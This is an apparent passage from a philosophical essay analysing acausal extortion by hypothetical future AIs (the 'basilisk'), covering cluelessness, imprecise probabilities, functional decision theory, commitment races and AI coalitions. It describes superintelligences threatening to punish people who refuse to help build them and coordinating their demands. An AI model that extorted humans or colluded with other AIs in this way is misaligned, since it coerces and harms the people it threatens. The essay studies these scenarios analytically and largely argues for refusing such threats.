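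Greaves points out that the unforeseen good and bad effects of an action almost certainly don't cancel out. If each of 10,000 independent effects is equally likely to add 1 or subtract 1, the total will typically be about 100 away from zero, and this distance tends to grow with the number of effects. But the *expected* total is zero, which is enough for making a decision. Helping an old lady across the road might lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but not helping her might too, and each story is as plausible as the other. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness, and thinks that equal probabilities are clearly right here. Likewise, the threats from A and B would cancel if their expected harms were equal.

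In complex cluelessness, there are some reasons to think that one option's unforeseen consequences would tend to be substantially better, different reasons to think the same of the alternative, and it is unclear how to weigh them. Greaves's example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity whose insecticide-treated bed nets save children's lives and so affect the size of the population. Researchers disagree about whether the population ends up larger or smaller, and it is also unclear whether a larger one would be good. The arguments that the world has too many people aren't mirror images of the arguments that it has too few, so the lack of a settled answer is no reason to give both conclusions the same probability.

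*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that the simple cases are a problem too. If that is right, the cancellation reply would fail even in its easiest cases. Otherwise, the programmer can ask whether each threat has an exact counterpart on the other side.

Some opposing threats cancel out. One AI might punish everyone who helped to build A while wearing a green jumper, and another might punish everyone who declined to help while wearing one. The agent has no reason to think either AI more likely, so she can treat the two threats as cancelling out. Cargile's example of gods who each love a different number is similar.

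The threats that people actually worry about have no such counterparts. The main reason to expect punishment for declining is that almost any AI would benefit from being built. The main reasons to expect punishment for helping are that A's rivals would lose if it succeeded, and that powerful agents might want to discourage extortion. This looks like complex cluelessness, because the strength of these reasons depends on different things, such as how many dangerous designs are competing and how often an AI would carry out its threats.

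That may be less alarming than it sounds. Greaves notes that choosing a degree course, having children or giving up caffeine can meet the same three conditions, and most people make such decisions without much distress.

### A range of probabilities

Greaves and Mogensen both consider representing this state of mind with an *imprecise credence*, a degree of belief given by a range of probabilities instead of a single number. A set of probability functions represents the person's beliefs, and each function gives an exact probability to every relevant claim.

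Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, opposes using ranges of probabilities but explains their appeal well with an example. A stranger in the street takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a smaller tube of toothpaste. There is no obvious reason to set the probability that the next object is toothpaste at 54 percent, or 91, or 18. A range such as 10 to 80 percent seems more suitable.

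The programmer can likewise let pA be anywhere from 0.0005 to 0.002, while pB stays at 0.001.

| pA | Score for helping A | Score for declining | Helping minus declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −10 | −2 | −8 |
| 0.001 | −10 | −7 | −3 |
| 0.0013 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| 0.002 | −10 | −17 | +7 |

Helping A may be worse than declining by as much as 8, better by as much as 7, or anything in between. If she finds a further moral objection to A that raises her conscience's preference for declining from 3 to 4, the range becomes −9 to +6, and she still cannot tell which option is better. If the threats truly cancelled, any advantage, even 0.001, would settle the matter. Here, declining is better throughout the range only if her conscience favours it by more than 10.

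A narrower range could still be enough to settle her choice. If pA were between 0.0008 and 0.0012, she couldn't say which threat was more likely, but declining would be better by at least 1 whatever the true figure. So her ignorance matters only if the threats could favour helping by more than the weight she gives her conscience.

There is no accepted way to decide how wide the range should be. Mogensen admits that he can't prove that people's beliefs about the long-term effects of bed nets must be as spread out as his argument requires, and he relies partly on intuition. One proposal is that the range should include every chance that the evidence leaves open. James Joyce, a philosopher of probability, gives a counterexample in which someone draws a coin from an urn that contains, for every coin biased towards one side, another coin equally biased towards the other. A person who knows this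 has no idea how the coin is biased, but they should still give each side a probability of exactly 1/2. The programmer would be in the same position if she knew that possible AIs came in equally likely pairs with opposite demands, but she doesn't know that.

### Rules for choosing

When different probability functions in the set favour different options, the programmer needs a rule that goes beyond maximising expected utility. Mogensen defends the *maximality rule*, under which an option is permissible unless another has higher expected utility according to every probability function in the set. Under this rule, the programmer may help A or decline.

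Mogensen applies the rule to a choice between two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for about $4,500, on a 2018 estimate. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on a special experience for a seriously ill child. But a tiny effect on the risk of human extinction could outweigh either benefit, and nobody knows which donation would have the better effect. Under the rule, a person who wants only to do the most good may therefore choose either charity. Mogensen is inclined to think that giving to the Against Malaria Foundation is better anyway, but he knows of no decision theory that supports this without understating how uncertain we are.

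The rule gives the programmer some protection from enormous stakes. If both AIs threaten a harm of 10⁹, the difference between helping and declining ranges from about −500,000 to about +1,000,000. When her probabilities were exact, a forum post that made A more likely by one part in 100,000 was enough to reverse her decision. Now the same post moves one end of the range by 5 and the other by 20, and she may still decline.

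But the maximality rule also permits her to obey, so it doesn't show that her own values should decide, as premises 3 and 4 of the cancellation argument were supposed to. She could adopt a policy of following her conscience whenever the rule leaves the choice open, but she would need a separate reason for that policy.

One alternative Greaves considers is a stricter rule, under which an option is permissible only if no other option does better according to any probability function in the set. Neither helping nor declining would then be permissible for the programmer. Another is that there is no fact of the matter about whether she may help A. Greaves thinks this view best explains why such decisions are so uncomfortable. If both options were simply permissible, people could choose at random, as they can when two things are equally good.

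Another rule permits only options that are best according to at least one probability function. It agrees with maximality when there are two options, but not always when there are three. Suppose that A and B each punish everyone who doesn't help them. Their threats add up to 20, but A's share could be anything from 5 to 15. If the programmer's conscience favours helping neither by 8, staying out scores 8 − 20 = −12. Helping the AI with the heavier threat always scores at least −10, so staying out is never the best option and this rule forbids it. Maximality permits it, because she doesn't know which threat is heavier and helping either AI could score as little as −15, which is worse than staying out.

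A more cautious person might choose the option with the best worst-case expected utility. In the original choice between helping A and declining, helping always scores −10, while declining could score as low as −17. Under this rule, she should help A.

That result assumes she knows B's probability exactly. If pB could also be anywhere from 0.0005 to 0.002, helping A could score as low as −20, and she should decline. The worst cases of the two threats are then equal, so declining comes out ahead by 3, the full margin from her conscience. The threats cancel in a sense, but only if the upper limits of the two ranges roughly match, and she is hardly better placed to know those limits than the probabilities themselves.

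Mogensen objects mainly that the rule is too pessimistic. Rationality may permit someone to act as if the worst estimate were correct, but surely doesn't require it. A person who follows the rule may also pay to avoid free information.

### Elga's argument for exact probabilities

Elga concludes that perfectly rational people always have exact probabilities, because he thinks there is no acceptable rule for choosing with imprecise ones. His argument uses two bets, offered one after the other. The dry bet pays $15 if it doesn't rain tomorrow and costs $10 if it does. The wet bet pays $15 if it rains and costs $10 if it doesn't. A person who takes both is certain to gain $5.

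Suppose her probability of rain is anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. The dry bet then has an expected value between −$5 and $12.50, and the wet bet between −$7.50 and $10. Under maximality she may refuse each bet. If she refuses both, she gives up the certain $5 she would get by taking both, even though she knew in advance what the bets would be. Elga finds this absurd. Nobody with an exact probability would refuse both, because at least one bet would have a positive expected value.

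The programmer could make a similar mistake. Suppose that, after deciding about A, she gets a separate chance to help B. A would punish her for accepting and B would punish her for refusing, each with the same probability and harm as before, in addition to any penalty for her first choice. Her conscience again favours refusing by 3. Helping B could be better than refusing by 2 or worse by 13, so maximality permits it. If she helps both AIs, she faces B's penalty for the first choice and A's for the second; if she refuses both, she faces A's for the first and B's for the second. Her expected harm is the same either way, whatever pA is, so refusing both is better by the 6 that her conscience assigns to the two refusals. The threats therefore cancel across the two decisions, although she could not settle either decision alone.

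Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga assumes too much about how a rational person handles a series of choices, and that people with imprecise credences can make such choices sensibly. One way to do this is to accept that a series of choices can be irrational even when each choice is rational. The programmer could plan both decisions together and rule out helping both AIs, while leaving each single decision open.

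Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend the worst-case rule instead. A person who thinks ahead can see that if she takes the dry bet, she will take the wet bet too, because adding the wet bet turns a possible loss into a certain gain of $5. If she refuses the dry bet, she will refuse the wet one and gain nothing. She therefore takes both. This reasoning answers Elga's example, but the worst-case rule is the one under which the programmer obeyed A when only A's probability was uncertain.

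Even if Elga is right, his argument doesn't show that the threats cancel out. He allows that the same evidence may permit several different exact probabilities. One reasonable programmer might settle on 0.0008 for pA and decline, and another might settle on 0.0014 and help. Using the midpoint of the range doesn't solve the problem either, because a small change in the range can reverse the decision. The midpoint between 0.0005 and 0.002 is 0.00125, at which declining is better by 0.5. If the upper limit were 0.0022, the midpoint would be 0.00135, and helping would be better by 0.5. Elga also rejects this method, arguing that if the evidence is too vague to give a person an exact probability, it would be strange if it gave her exact betting odds.

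### Setting aside what is unclear

Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, propose that people set aside the consequences they are clueless about and decide based on the rest. A donor choosing between bed nets and the special experience would set aside the nets' distant effects and choose the nets, because their immediate benefits are clearly greater. This sounds like the conscience policy, and it could give the agent a reason to follow its conscience, which maximality does not.

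The proposal considers separately each person or place that a decision affects, which Kollin and colleagues call beneficiaries. In the *bottom-up* version, a person sets aside each beneficiary for whom it is unclear which option is better, then adds up the expected effects on the others. Suppose the AIs would harm only the programmer, and the 3 in favour of declining consists of benefits to other people. Helping A could be worse for her than declining by 5 or better by 10, so she sets herself aside. Declining is better for everyone else by 3 in total, so she should decline.

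But Kollin and colleagues suggest that short episodes of a life, or regions of space and time, may serve better as beneficiaries than whole people. If A and B would punish the programmer in different places, she could count each place as a separate beneficiary. In A's place declining is clearly worse, by somewhere between 5 and 20, and in B's place helping is clearly worse, by 10. She therefore sets nothing aside, adds everything up, and gets the original range of −8 to +7. So the proposal depends on how she divides up the beneficiaries, much as the principle of indifference depends on how she divides up the possibilities.

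In the *top-down* version, she looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for which the better option is clear. If all the threatened harm falls on one beneficiary, the largest such group is everyone else, and she should decline. If the harms fall in two places, there are two such groups: other people together with B's place, who do better by 13 if she declines, and other people together with A's place, who do better by between 2 and 17 if she helps. Because the better option differs between the two groups, she again has no answer.

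Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version because the bottom-up version can favour an option that does less good in total whatever happens. Suppose a coin of unknown bias will decide between two strangers. One option gives 1 to a friend and 10 to the stranger who wins the toss. The other gives nothing to the friend and 20 to the stranger who loses. The second option does more good in total however the coin lands (20 against 11), but because the coin's bias is unknown, it is unclear which option is better for either stranger alone. Someone using the bottom-up version therefore sets both strangers aside and chooses the first option, which is better for the friend. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) nevertheless defends the bottom-up version.

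Both versions can also rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A. A person who followed such a ranking one choice at a time could end up with a slightly worse version of the option she started with. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by having her plan the whole series of choices in advance and discard plans that are clearly worse than others.

Bracketing may also remove the considerations her conscience depends on. If she wants to decline because she fears A's effects on the distant future, but others reasonably expect those effects to be good, she may have to set that fear aside along with the threats. Bracketing supports the conscience policy most clearly when her reasons for declining are more definite than the threats, such as a promise to a colleague who would suffer if she broke it.

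### AIs nobody has thought of

The programmer's range includes only the threats she has considered. There may be possible AIs that nobody has imagined, with equally unimagined reasons to punish people. Kollin and colleagues represent such possibilities by a *catchall*, a single proposition that stands for everything a person has failed to think of. Philosophers of science use the same device for theories that scientists haven't invented, and some have argued that there is no principled way to choose its probability.

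Suppose the threats from the AIs she knows about cancel exactly, and that unknown AIs could add up to 10 to the expected harm of either option. Declining would be better by 13 if the unknown AIs all punished helping, but helping would be better by 7 if they all punished declining. So exact cancellation among the known threats is not enough to settle her decision.

Even for AIs she has never imagined, she has general reasons to expect punishment for one option and general reasons to expect it for the other, since these AIs would probably also benefit from existing and would also have rivals. So she can't treat this as simple cluelessness, where she would have no reasons either way. She also can't check that every unknown AI has a counterpart, because she can't describe any of them.

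Anthony DiGiovanni, who co-wrote the bracketing proposal, has argued that this kind of ignorance affects every attempt to improve the world. According to *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, he thinks our evidence about the future is so poor that estimates of an action's overall impact should be severely indeterminate. A commenter on the forum post *Bracketing cluelessness* adds that setting consequences aside doesn't remove the problem, because unknown influences may affect even the consequences that seem clear. Another forum post, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, links to Elga's paper of the same title and presents his case for exact probabilities as a reason not to worry about DiGiovanni's argument. The competition received 76 essays, according to *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, August 2026). The judges, who included DiGiovanni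 and Mogensen, awarded several prizes but not the special prize of up to $50,000.

Unknown AIs also weaken the case for obeying A. If A were the only AI the programmer had thought of, helping it would be better than declining by 7. Unknown AIs could add as much as 10 in harm to either choice, so helping could be anywhere from 17 better to 3 worse than declining. Under maximality, she may therefore follow her conscience, even though she can't name an AI that would punish her for helping.

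## An AI that threatens only those who would give in

So far, we have given A's threat the same weight whatever kind of person the programmer is. But A makes the threat to get help, and punishing people uses up resources. If A can predict how people respond to threats, it has no reason to threaten someone who would never give in. The danger to the programmer then depends on her policy for responding to threats, and she may have a reason to follow her conscience even if no other AI opposes A.

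### The threatener's calculation

Let *g* be what A gains when a person obeys, *k* what it costs A to punish a person who disobeys, and *q* the probability that the person obeys. Suppose that A always carries out its threats and that nobody would help it without one. Threatening a person then pays only if

*q* × *g* > (1 − *q*) × *k*.

Both *g* and *k* are amounts of whatever A values, so they are on a different scale from the harm A would do. If *g* is 5 and *k* is 1, A breaks even when *q* is 1/6.

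| Probability of obeying | A's expected gain | A's expected cost | Net result for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| 1/6 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | +2 |

Against someone who is certain to refuse, a threat only costs A resources.

The break-even probability is *k* / (*g* + *k*), so it falls as A gains more from obedience relative to what it loses by punishing. If *g* were 1,000 times *k*, A would profit from threatening anyone with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving in. *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists three conditions for extortion to work well: the threatener could gain much more than it could lose, the victim has little to gain by resisting compared with what they could lose, and the threat would hurt the victim much more than the threatener. A superintelligence might lose almost nothing by punishing a human, but one human's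 help might also be worth almost nothing to it, so the ratio of *g* to *k* is hard to guess.

Suppose A is the only AI that matters, its threat would weigh 10, and it predicts the programmer perfectly. If she is disposed to give in, she helps A and scores 0. If she is disposed to refuse, A doesn't threaten her, so she declines and scores 3. When the threat didn't depend on her disposition, declining scored −7, so she did better to obey. Her refusal now removes both the danger and the pressure to obey, whereas cancellation removed only the pressure.

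This protection weakens if A makes mistakes. If A has a probability *e* of mistaking a refuser for someone who would give in, her expected harm from refusing is 10 × *e*, and refusing is better as long as *e* is below 30 percent. For a harm of 10⁹, the 10 becomes a million, and refusing is better only if A's error rate is below 3 in a million. Very large threatened harms are therefore a problem for this defence too.

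### Functional decision theory and blackmail

Functional decision theory supports refusal in a similar case, the mechanical blackmail problem. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a blackmailer with information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that would publish it and cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only a $1,000 payment from the victim can stop it. She predicts the victim perfectly and runs the program only if she expects payment. The victim receives her letter and has 24 hours to decide whether to pay.

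People who follow causal decision theory pay, because the program is already running and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can predict this, so she knows it is safe to blackmail them. Before she made her prediction, they would even have paid for a way to bind themselves to refuse.

A victim who follows functional decision theory compares what would happen if their decision procedure led them to pay on receiving the letter with what would happen if it led them to refuse. If it led them to pay, the blackmailer would predict this, send the letter and collect $1,000. If it led them to refuse, she would predict that and almost certainly never send the letter. Refusing has the better outcome, so the victim refuses even after receiving the letter.

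If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09 percent of refusers, refusing costs $900 on average, which is still better than paying $1,000. Above 0.1 percent, the theory recommends paying. (The paper gives 0.011 percent as an example of a rate at which the victim should pay, but refusing would then cost only $110 on average, so this is presumably a typo for 0.11 percent.) Whether functional decision theory recommends refusing a threat therefore depends on how accurate the threatener's predictions are.

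In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill wrote that academic decision theorists did not take the theory seriously. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) later presented it in *The Journal of Philosophy*. MacAskill's main counterexample has two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will certainly kill anyone who takes that box, and the right one is empty but costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because she expected the person to take the right box. If she had expected them to take the left box, she would have put nothing in it. According to MacAskill, functional decision theory recommends the left box, because people whose procedure leads them to take it almost always save $100. He objects that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the better one.

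The example is a serious problem for holding to a policy after it has visibly failed. The programmer isn't in that position, since A doesn't exist yet and she can't see any punishment coming. But if she became certain that A would punish her for declining, she could no longer justify refusal by saying that it kept her safe. She would have to argue that the policy was still right in the one case where it harmed her. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz identifies the underlying idea as judging whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent. People who judge each act separately will probably find that unconvincing.

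### Giving in as an invitation

If the programmer gives in to A, other AIs have a reason to threaten her too, as interstice suggested by comparing giving in to paying danegeld. Interstice expected this to outweigh whatever she gained by obeying, partly because the agents most inclined to extort people are probably a minority.

Suppose that, without threats, a person scores 0 for helping A and 3 for declining, and that she always takes the option with the higher score. A threatens to subtract 10 if she declines, so she helps and scores 0. B, which would lose if A succeeded, then threatens to subtract 14 if she helps. Helping now scores −14 and declining −7, so she declines. If A raises its threat to 20, declining falls to −17 and she helps again, scoring −14. Her best available score has fallen from 0 to −7 to −14, and neither AI has a reason to stop as long as a larger threat would change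 her choice. The AIs would work through these escalating threats when predicting her choices, without sending any messages. A person known to refuse both AIs would have faced no threats and scored 3.

The weight of a threat partly depends on how its targets would respond. One commenter in the forum thread went further and said that there is no objective fact about whether acausal extortion works, because people create the incentive for it by acting on it. That is overstated, since the AIs' predictions of other people matter too.

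This is a problem for the programmer in the earlier examples, who followed her conscience only when the lean towards helping was below 3. An AI that understood her would know how large a threat it needed to make. If she ignores threats because she has calculated that they cancel out, she would obey if the calculation came out differently, and an AI could benefit by making sure it did. She is protected in the way described here only if she follows her conscience whether or not the threats balance.

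### Whether a person can be relied on to refuse

A contributor to the forum discussion *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* argued that nobody will try to blackmail a person who reliably ignores blackmail, so that person does better than one who sometimes gives in. Another contributor answered that a predictor who makes a threat must have calculated that it had some chance of working.

Even someone who has resolved to refuse may have a real chance of giving in. Horosphere doubted that committing not to obey the basilisk is simple. When another contributor recommended defiance, Horosphere agreed that it made sense, other things being equal, but said the possible punishment might make giving in necessary.

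The programmer doesn't have to be certain to refuse. If she has a 90 percent chance of refusing, *q* is 0.1 and A would lose 0.4 on average by threatening her. But if her help were worth 100 to A instead of 5, the break-even probability would be 1/101, and she would need about a 99 percent chance of refusing.

Someone who has already thought about the threat might seem too late to escape it. In an older forum exchange, one contributor argued that A could commit to punishing refusers before finding out what any particular person would do. A person could escape by committing to refuse before working out what A would do, but most people can't bind their later selves like this. The contributor made one exception, for people who can't or won't follow the argument to its end and so will never give in. If that is right, the basilisk endangers only the people who think about it most carefully, and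 Horosphere was afraid of already being one of them.

Others in that exchange replied that the timing of such decisions is irrelevant, and Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason. An agent who follows their theory need not commit itself in advance, because it always acts as it would have committed itself to act. The victim in their example refuses after reading the letter. By the same reasoning, a woman who studies the basilisk for a year and then declines to help A has the same policy on this question as one who never heard of it.

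Thinking about the threat matters if it makes her more likely to give in, which it may do by frightening her. Agreeing with functional decision theory doesn't make her follow it, so A would learn more about her policy from how she behaves when afraid than from which theory she accepts.

### Who commits first

A might try to make refusal pointless by committing first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, compares such contests to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to throw out their steering wheel wins. He calls agents who choose entirely by expected consequences, ignoring how a situation arose, bullies because they make threats whenever they expect them to work, and cowards because they give in to credible ones. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control the others.

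The table gives A's net result and the programmer's score, if A's commitment means that it will punish her for declining.

| | She refuses all threats | She gives in to committed AIs |
|---|---|---|
| A commits to punishing | A −1, programmer −7 | A +5, programmer 0 |
| A makes no threat | A 0, programmer 3 | A 0, programmer 3 |

A does best to make no threats if it knows that she refuses them all, but she does best to give in if she knows that A is committed to its threat. Both outcomes are stable because neither she nor A would gain by changing course alone. For any fixed choice by A, refusing never does better for her than giving in, so refusing helps her only by changing what A chooses.

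Someone on the forum who had worked through several such examples concluded that no general argument could prove that commitments protect people from blackmail, because an equally good argument would prove that blackmailers can commit to ignoring those commitments. That seems right if both sides are equally able to predict each other and to make binding commitments.

The programmer will make her choice long before A exists, but that doesn't settle the matter either, because Kokotajlo uses "first" to refer to the order in which the agents learn about each other's commitments. She has in effect moved first if A examines her conduct before deciding what threats are worth making, whereas A has if she imagined its commitment and is responding to it.

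She may have an advantage here, because the story assumes that A can predict how people reason. A can therefore learn her policy, but she has hardly any way to learn A's. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* defines the ability to commit as the ability to give others a model of one's future behaviour that matches one's own model. An AI could rewrite its code to bind itself and still fail to commit in this sense if the people it wanted to influence had no way to find out.

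Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races arise only between agents who respond foolishly to apparent commitments. In his example, one player proposes how to split $10 and keeps their share only if the other accepts. If the proposer demands $6 and Yudkowsky considers $5 fair, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then gets just under $5 on average, so making the demand early gains nothing. Similarly, the programmer could give in with any probability below 1/6 without making A's threat profitable. Kokotajlo is less sure that commitment races have a good solution, even in theory.

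Committing early can also harm whoever commits. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs each bind themselves to punish bullies severely, but they use different standard formulas for dividing gains fairly. Each later sees the other's demands as bullying, and they go to war. Kokotajlo himself once resolved to be updateless, that is, to keep to the policy that looked best before he learned anything, and was later glad that he had been unable to bind himself. If the programmer could bind herself never to respond to threats, she would need to be confident that she could tell a threat from a reasonable request.

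### Punishment that nobody could check

Even if the programmer might give in, A may have no reason to punish her for refusing. A's threat can influence her only through her beliefs about it, which is the basis of Yudkowsky's 2014 objection. The objection applies to easily frightened people as well as to those who would refuse.

Suppose she would help with probability 0.5 if A would really punish refusers, and with probability 0.5 − *d* if A would only seem to. Being an AI that really punishes gains A 5 × *d* on average, but A also loses 0.5 on average because it has to punish her in the half of cases where she refuses. A comes out ahead only if *d* is above 0.1. If she can't distinguish a real threat from an empty one, *d* is zero and A would waste its resources by punishing her.

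Telling them apart would be very hard. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* mentions that researchers have spent years trying to reproduce the functions of a small worm's nervous system, which has only 302 neurons, and still don't understand most of what it does. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* suggests that modelling an AI closely enough to make a specific deal with it would probably take at least a planet-sized brain. An answer in the forum thread added that the AI would know how little the human had been able to work out, and therefore that it could safely skip the punishment.

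Horosphere replied that a detailed model might be unnecessary. Yudkowsky had suggested that it could be rational to cooperate with an AI from another universe in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Nobody could know such an AI in detail either, so if cooperation can work with that little knowledge, extortion might too.

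Newcomb's problem supports this up to a point. Horosphere compared the human who imagines the basilisk to the predictor in that problem, and the basilisk to the player whose choice the predictor tries to foresee. MacAskill notes that such a predictor only has to do better than chance. If the closed box may hold £1,000,000, the open one holds £1,000, and the predictor is right 50.1 percent of the time, taking only the closed box is worth £501,000 on average, and taking both is worth £500,000. In the same way, if A would gain a million times as much from her help as it would lose by punishing her, following through could be worthwhile even if *d* were only one in a million.

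So a rough model could be enough in principle, but it has to be connected with what A would do. If the programmer expects punishment because a story frightened her, she would expect it just as strongly from an AI that was never going to punish anyone, and *d* would still be zero. A sound general argument that superintelligences carry out their threats could provide the connection, because the AI would follow the same argument, but nobody in these discussions has produced one.

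An AI could also have some other motive for punishing people who refuse. *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* suggests that the AI might suspect it was in a simulation and would be punished for failing to punish others. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no decision theory can protect people from someone who punishes them for using it. An AI that simply hated refusers would not be deterred by losing *k* each time it punished one.

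### One refusal among many

A might not choose its targets individually. If it adopts one policy towards everybody, its choice of policy depends on the average response, and a single refusal may make no difference.

Suppose that A threatens 1,000 people and 200 of them give in. A gains 5 from each person who gives in and loses 1 for each person it punishes, so its net gain is 1,000 − 800 = 200. If the programmer had been one of the 200 and refused instead, the net gain would have been 194, and A would still have made the threat. Her refusal changes A's decision only if exactly 166 of the others give in, because A would then gain 2 if she obeyed and lose 4 if she refused. Otherwise she faces the same fixed threat as before, and without a B to offset it, she does better to help.

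Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar problem with ten voters. Each can pay $1,000 to vote, and each receives $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. If they all follow causal decision theory and know this about one another, none votes unless they already expect the others to. If they all follow functional decision theory, each realises that the others will reason the same way, and they all vote. Likewise, if the 1,000 people reasoned as the programmer does, she could expect them to refuse if she did, and A would lose 1,000 by threatening them.

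But people respond to the basilisk for many reasons, and most have never heard of functional decision theory. MacAskill points out that a predictor might rely on crude statistics, such as a tendency of Scots to take one box and of the English to take two. On his reading, functional decision theory treats this as a mere correlation and gives the same advice as causal decision theory. If A only knows what share of programmers give in, this programmer's reasoning has little to do with A's prediction, and she can't count on her refusal to protect her.

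Other people's behaviour might protect her anyway. A contributor to *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* had the impression, not based on a survey, that nobody changes how much they invest in creating AI because of the basilisk. If only 1 person in 10,000 gave in, threatening everyone would benefit the AI only if it gained more from that person's obedience than it lost by punishing the other 9,999.

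A would do better to threaten only the people who were likely to obey, if it could identify them easily. Refusers would then be safe whatever others did. People whose anxiety made them unusually likely to give in would no longer be protected by other people's refusals, and their safety would depend mainly on whether A had any reason to carry out its threats. If A threatened only people who were certain to obey, it would never have to punish anyone.

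### When conscience agrees with the threat

The programmer does the same thing under the conscience policy and a refusal policy as long as her conscience opposes helping A. But if her conscience favours helping by 3, because she expects A to cure diseases, she helps A under the conscience policy.

Whether refusal allows this depends on what it means. If it means never changing her conduct because of a threat, she may help as long as she would have done so anyway. If she would have stayed out through laziness, the refusal policy gives her no reason to act differently, while the conscience policy requires her to help. If refusal means never doing what an extorter demands, she has to decline to help even if her conscience favours helping, and she gives up the 3. Under that stricter rule, an AI that wanted her to decline could also manipulate her by demanding her help.

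When she helps for reasons of her own, A gains nothing from having threatened her. The original calculation assumed that nobody would help without a threat. If a person would have helped with probability *q*₀ anyway, the threat pays only if

(*q* − *q*₀) × *g* > (1 − *q*) × *k*.

Someone who follows the conscience policy is equally likely to help with or without the threat, so the left side is zero and the AI can never gain by threatening her. In this respect, the conscience policy deters threats just as well as strict defiance does, and it also lets her do what she thinks is right.

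When her conscience leads her to help A, her conduct looks the same as giving in. Suppose that 1,000 people all follow their consciences, and 200 of them help A because they think it will do good. If A saw only what they did, it might conclude that 20 percent of people give in, which is above the threshold of 1/6, and expect a net gain of 200 from threatening them. In fact the threat would leave A 800 worse off, because the 200 would have helped anyway, and the 800 people who declined would be punished because of A's mistake. If the 200 had refused to do anything an extorter demanded, A could not have mistaken their help for giving in.

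This is an advantage of strict defiance, though probably a small one. An AI that can predict how people reason should usually be able to tell whether someone is helping out of agreement or fear. It could also check how many people helped without ever having heard of the threat. If that was also 20 percent, the threat made no difference.

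## AIs that agree on a demand, or that judge conscience itself

The examples so far have treated the possible AIs as separate agents, each with its own demand, but Horosphere doubted that they would stay separate. Much of the appeal of timeless decision theory is that it solves coordination problems. Horosphere thought that agents able to use it to compete could probably also use it to cooperate, since they would gain more by cooperating. If the AIs stopped competing for human helpers, they could unite behind the demand that people build a powerful AI, which nearly all of them want. Their demands would then no longer conflict, and the cancellation argument would fail at its second premise.

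### One demand from many AIs

Suppose there are ten possible AIs, each of which adds 1 unit of expected harm to any option it punishes, and the programmer's conscience favours staying out of AI work by 3 units. If each AI punishes everyone who doesn't help it, staying out scores 3 − 10 = −7. Helping one of them scores −9, because the other nine still punish her, so she should stay out. But if all ten agree to spare anyone who helps any of them, helping scores 0 and she should obey. The agreement alone changes the result, since the AIs are no more likely to exist and no harsher than before.

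The agreement doesn't have to be unanimous. In the table, some of the ten AIs punish people for staying out, and the rest punish people for helping.

| AIs backing the demand | AIs opposing it | Score for staying out | Score for helping | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | −2 | −5 | Stay out, by 3 |
| 6 | 4 | −3 | −4 | Stay out, by 1 |
| 7 | 3 | −4 | −3 | Help, by 1 |
| 8 | 2 | −5 | −2 | Help, by 3 |
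| 10 | 0 | −7 | 0 | Help, by 7 |

An AI that switches to backing the demand moves the lean by 2, because it makes staying out more dangerous and helping less so. One such switch, from six against four to seven against three, is therefore enough to reverse the programmer's decision. The coalition may not need to win its opponents over. If six AIs back the demand and two of the four opponents drop their counter-threats, helping scores −2 and staying out still scores −3, so she should help.

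The size of the majority the coalition needs depends on the weight of each threat. If each AI added 0.2, even a unanimous demand would produce a lean of only 2, and she could still follow her conscience. If each added 100, a majority of six to four would produce a lean of 200, and only an even split would leave her free.

### Whether the AIs would unite

Interstice replied that AIs without human values have too little in common to be natural allies, and that people may group them together only because they know so little about any of them. Horosphere answered that these AIs would have similar instrumental goals, such as turning as much of the universe as possible into themselves.

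But two agents can have goals of the same form and still be enemies. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) gives the example of superintelligences that each want high reward for themselves. If humans built another one that wanted high reward for itself, the existing ones might gain very little. They would rather humans built one that wanted *them* to get high reward. Similarly, A wants people to build A, and people building some AI is at best a substitute for that.

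Bostrom also asks whether superintelligences that exist because their makers failed to give them the intended values would want humans to fail too. If such failures usually produce the same goal, these superintelligences may well want humans to fail. If failures produce several competing goals that each require vast resources, they may prefer humans to succeed. Bostrom thinks that, for all anyone knows, nearly all failures might lead in the same direction. Horosphere's coalition therefore depends partly on whether failures usually produce the same goal, which nobody has established.

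AIs with different goals might still form a coalition if they agreed to pursue a mix of those goals. In *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes a "values handshake" between an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and another that wants to fill it with thumbtacks. If both know that the first has a 60 percent chance of winning a war between them, they can avoid the war by rewriting themselves as a single AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. If two rival AIs had such an agreement, each would care much less about which of them people built, because either one would pursue the mix.

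This is a better answer to interstice than the appeal to similar goals, but it has two difficulties. Alexander's two AIs both exist and can check each other's programming, whereas only one of A and B may ever exist. If only B does, it has to keep a bargain with an AI that never existed. The bargain would also be open to AIs that care about humans, and they could ask for an end to the punishments as a condition of joining.

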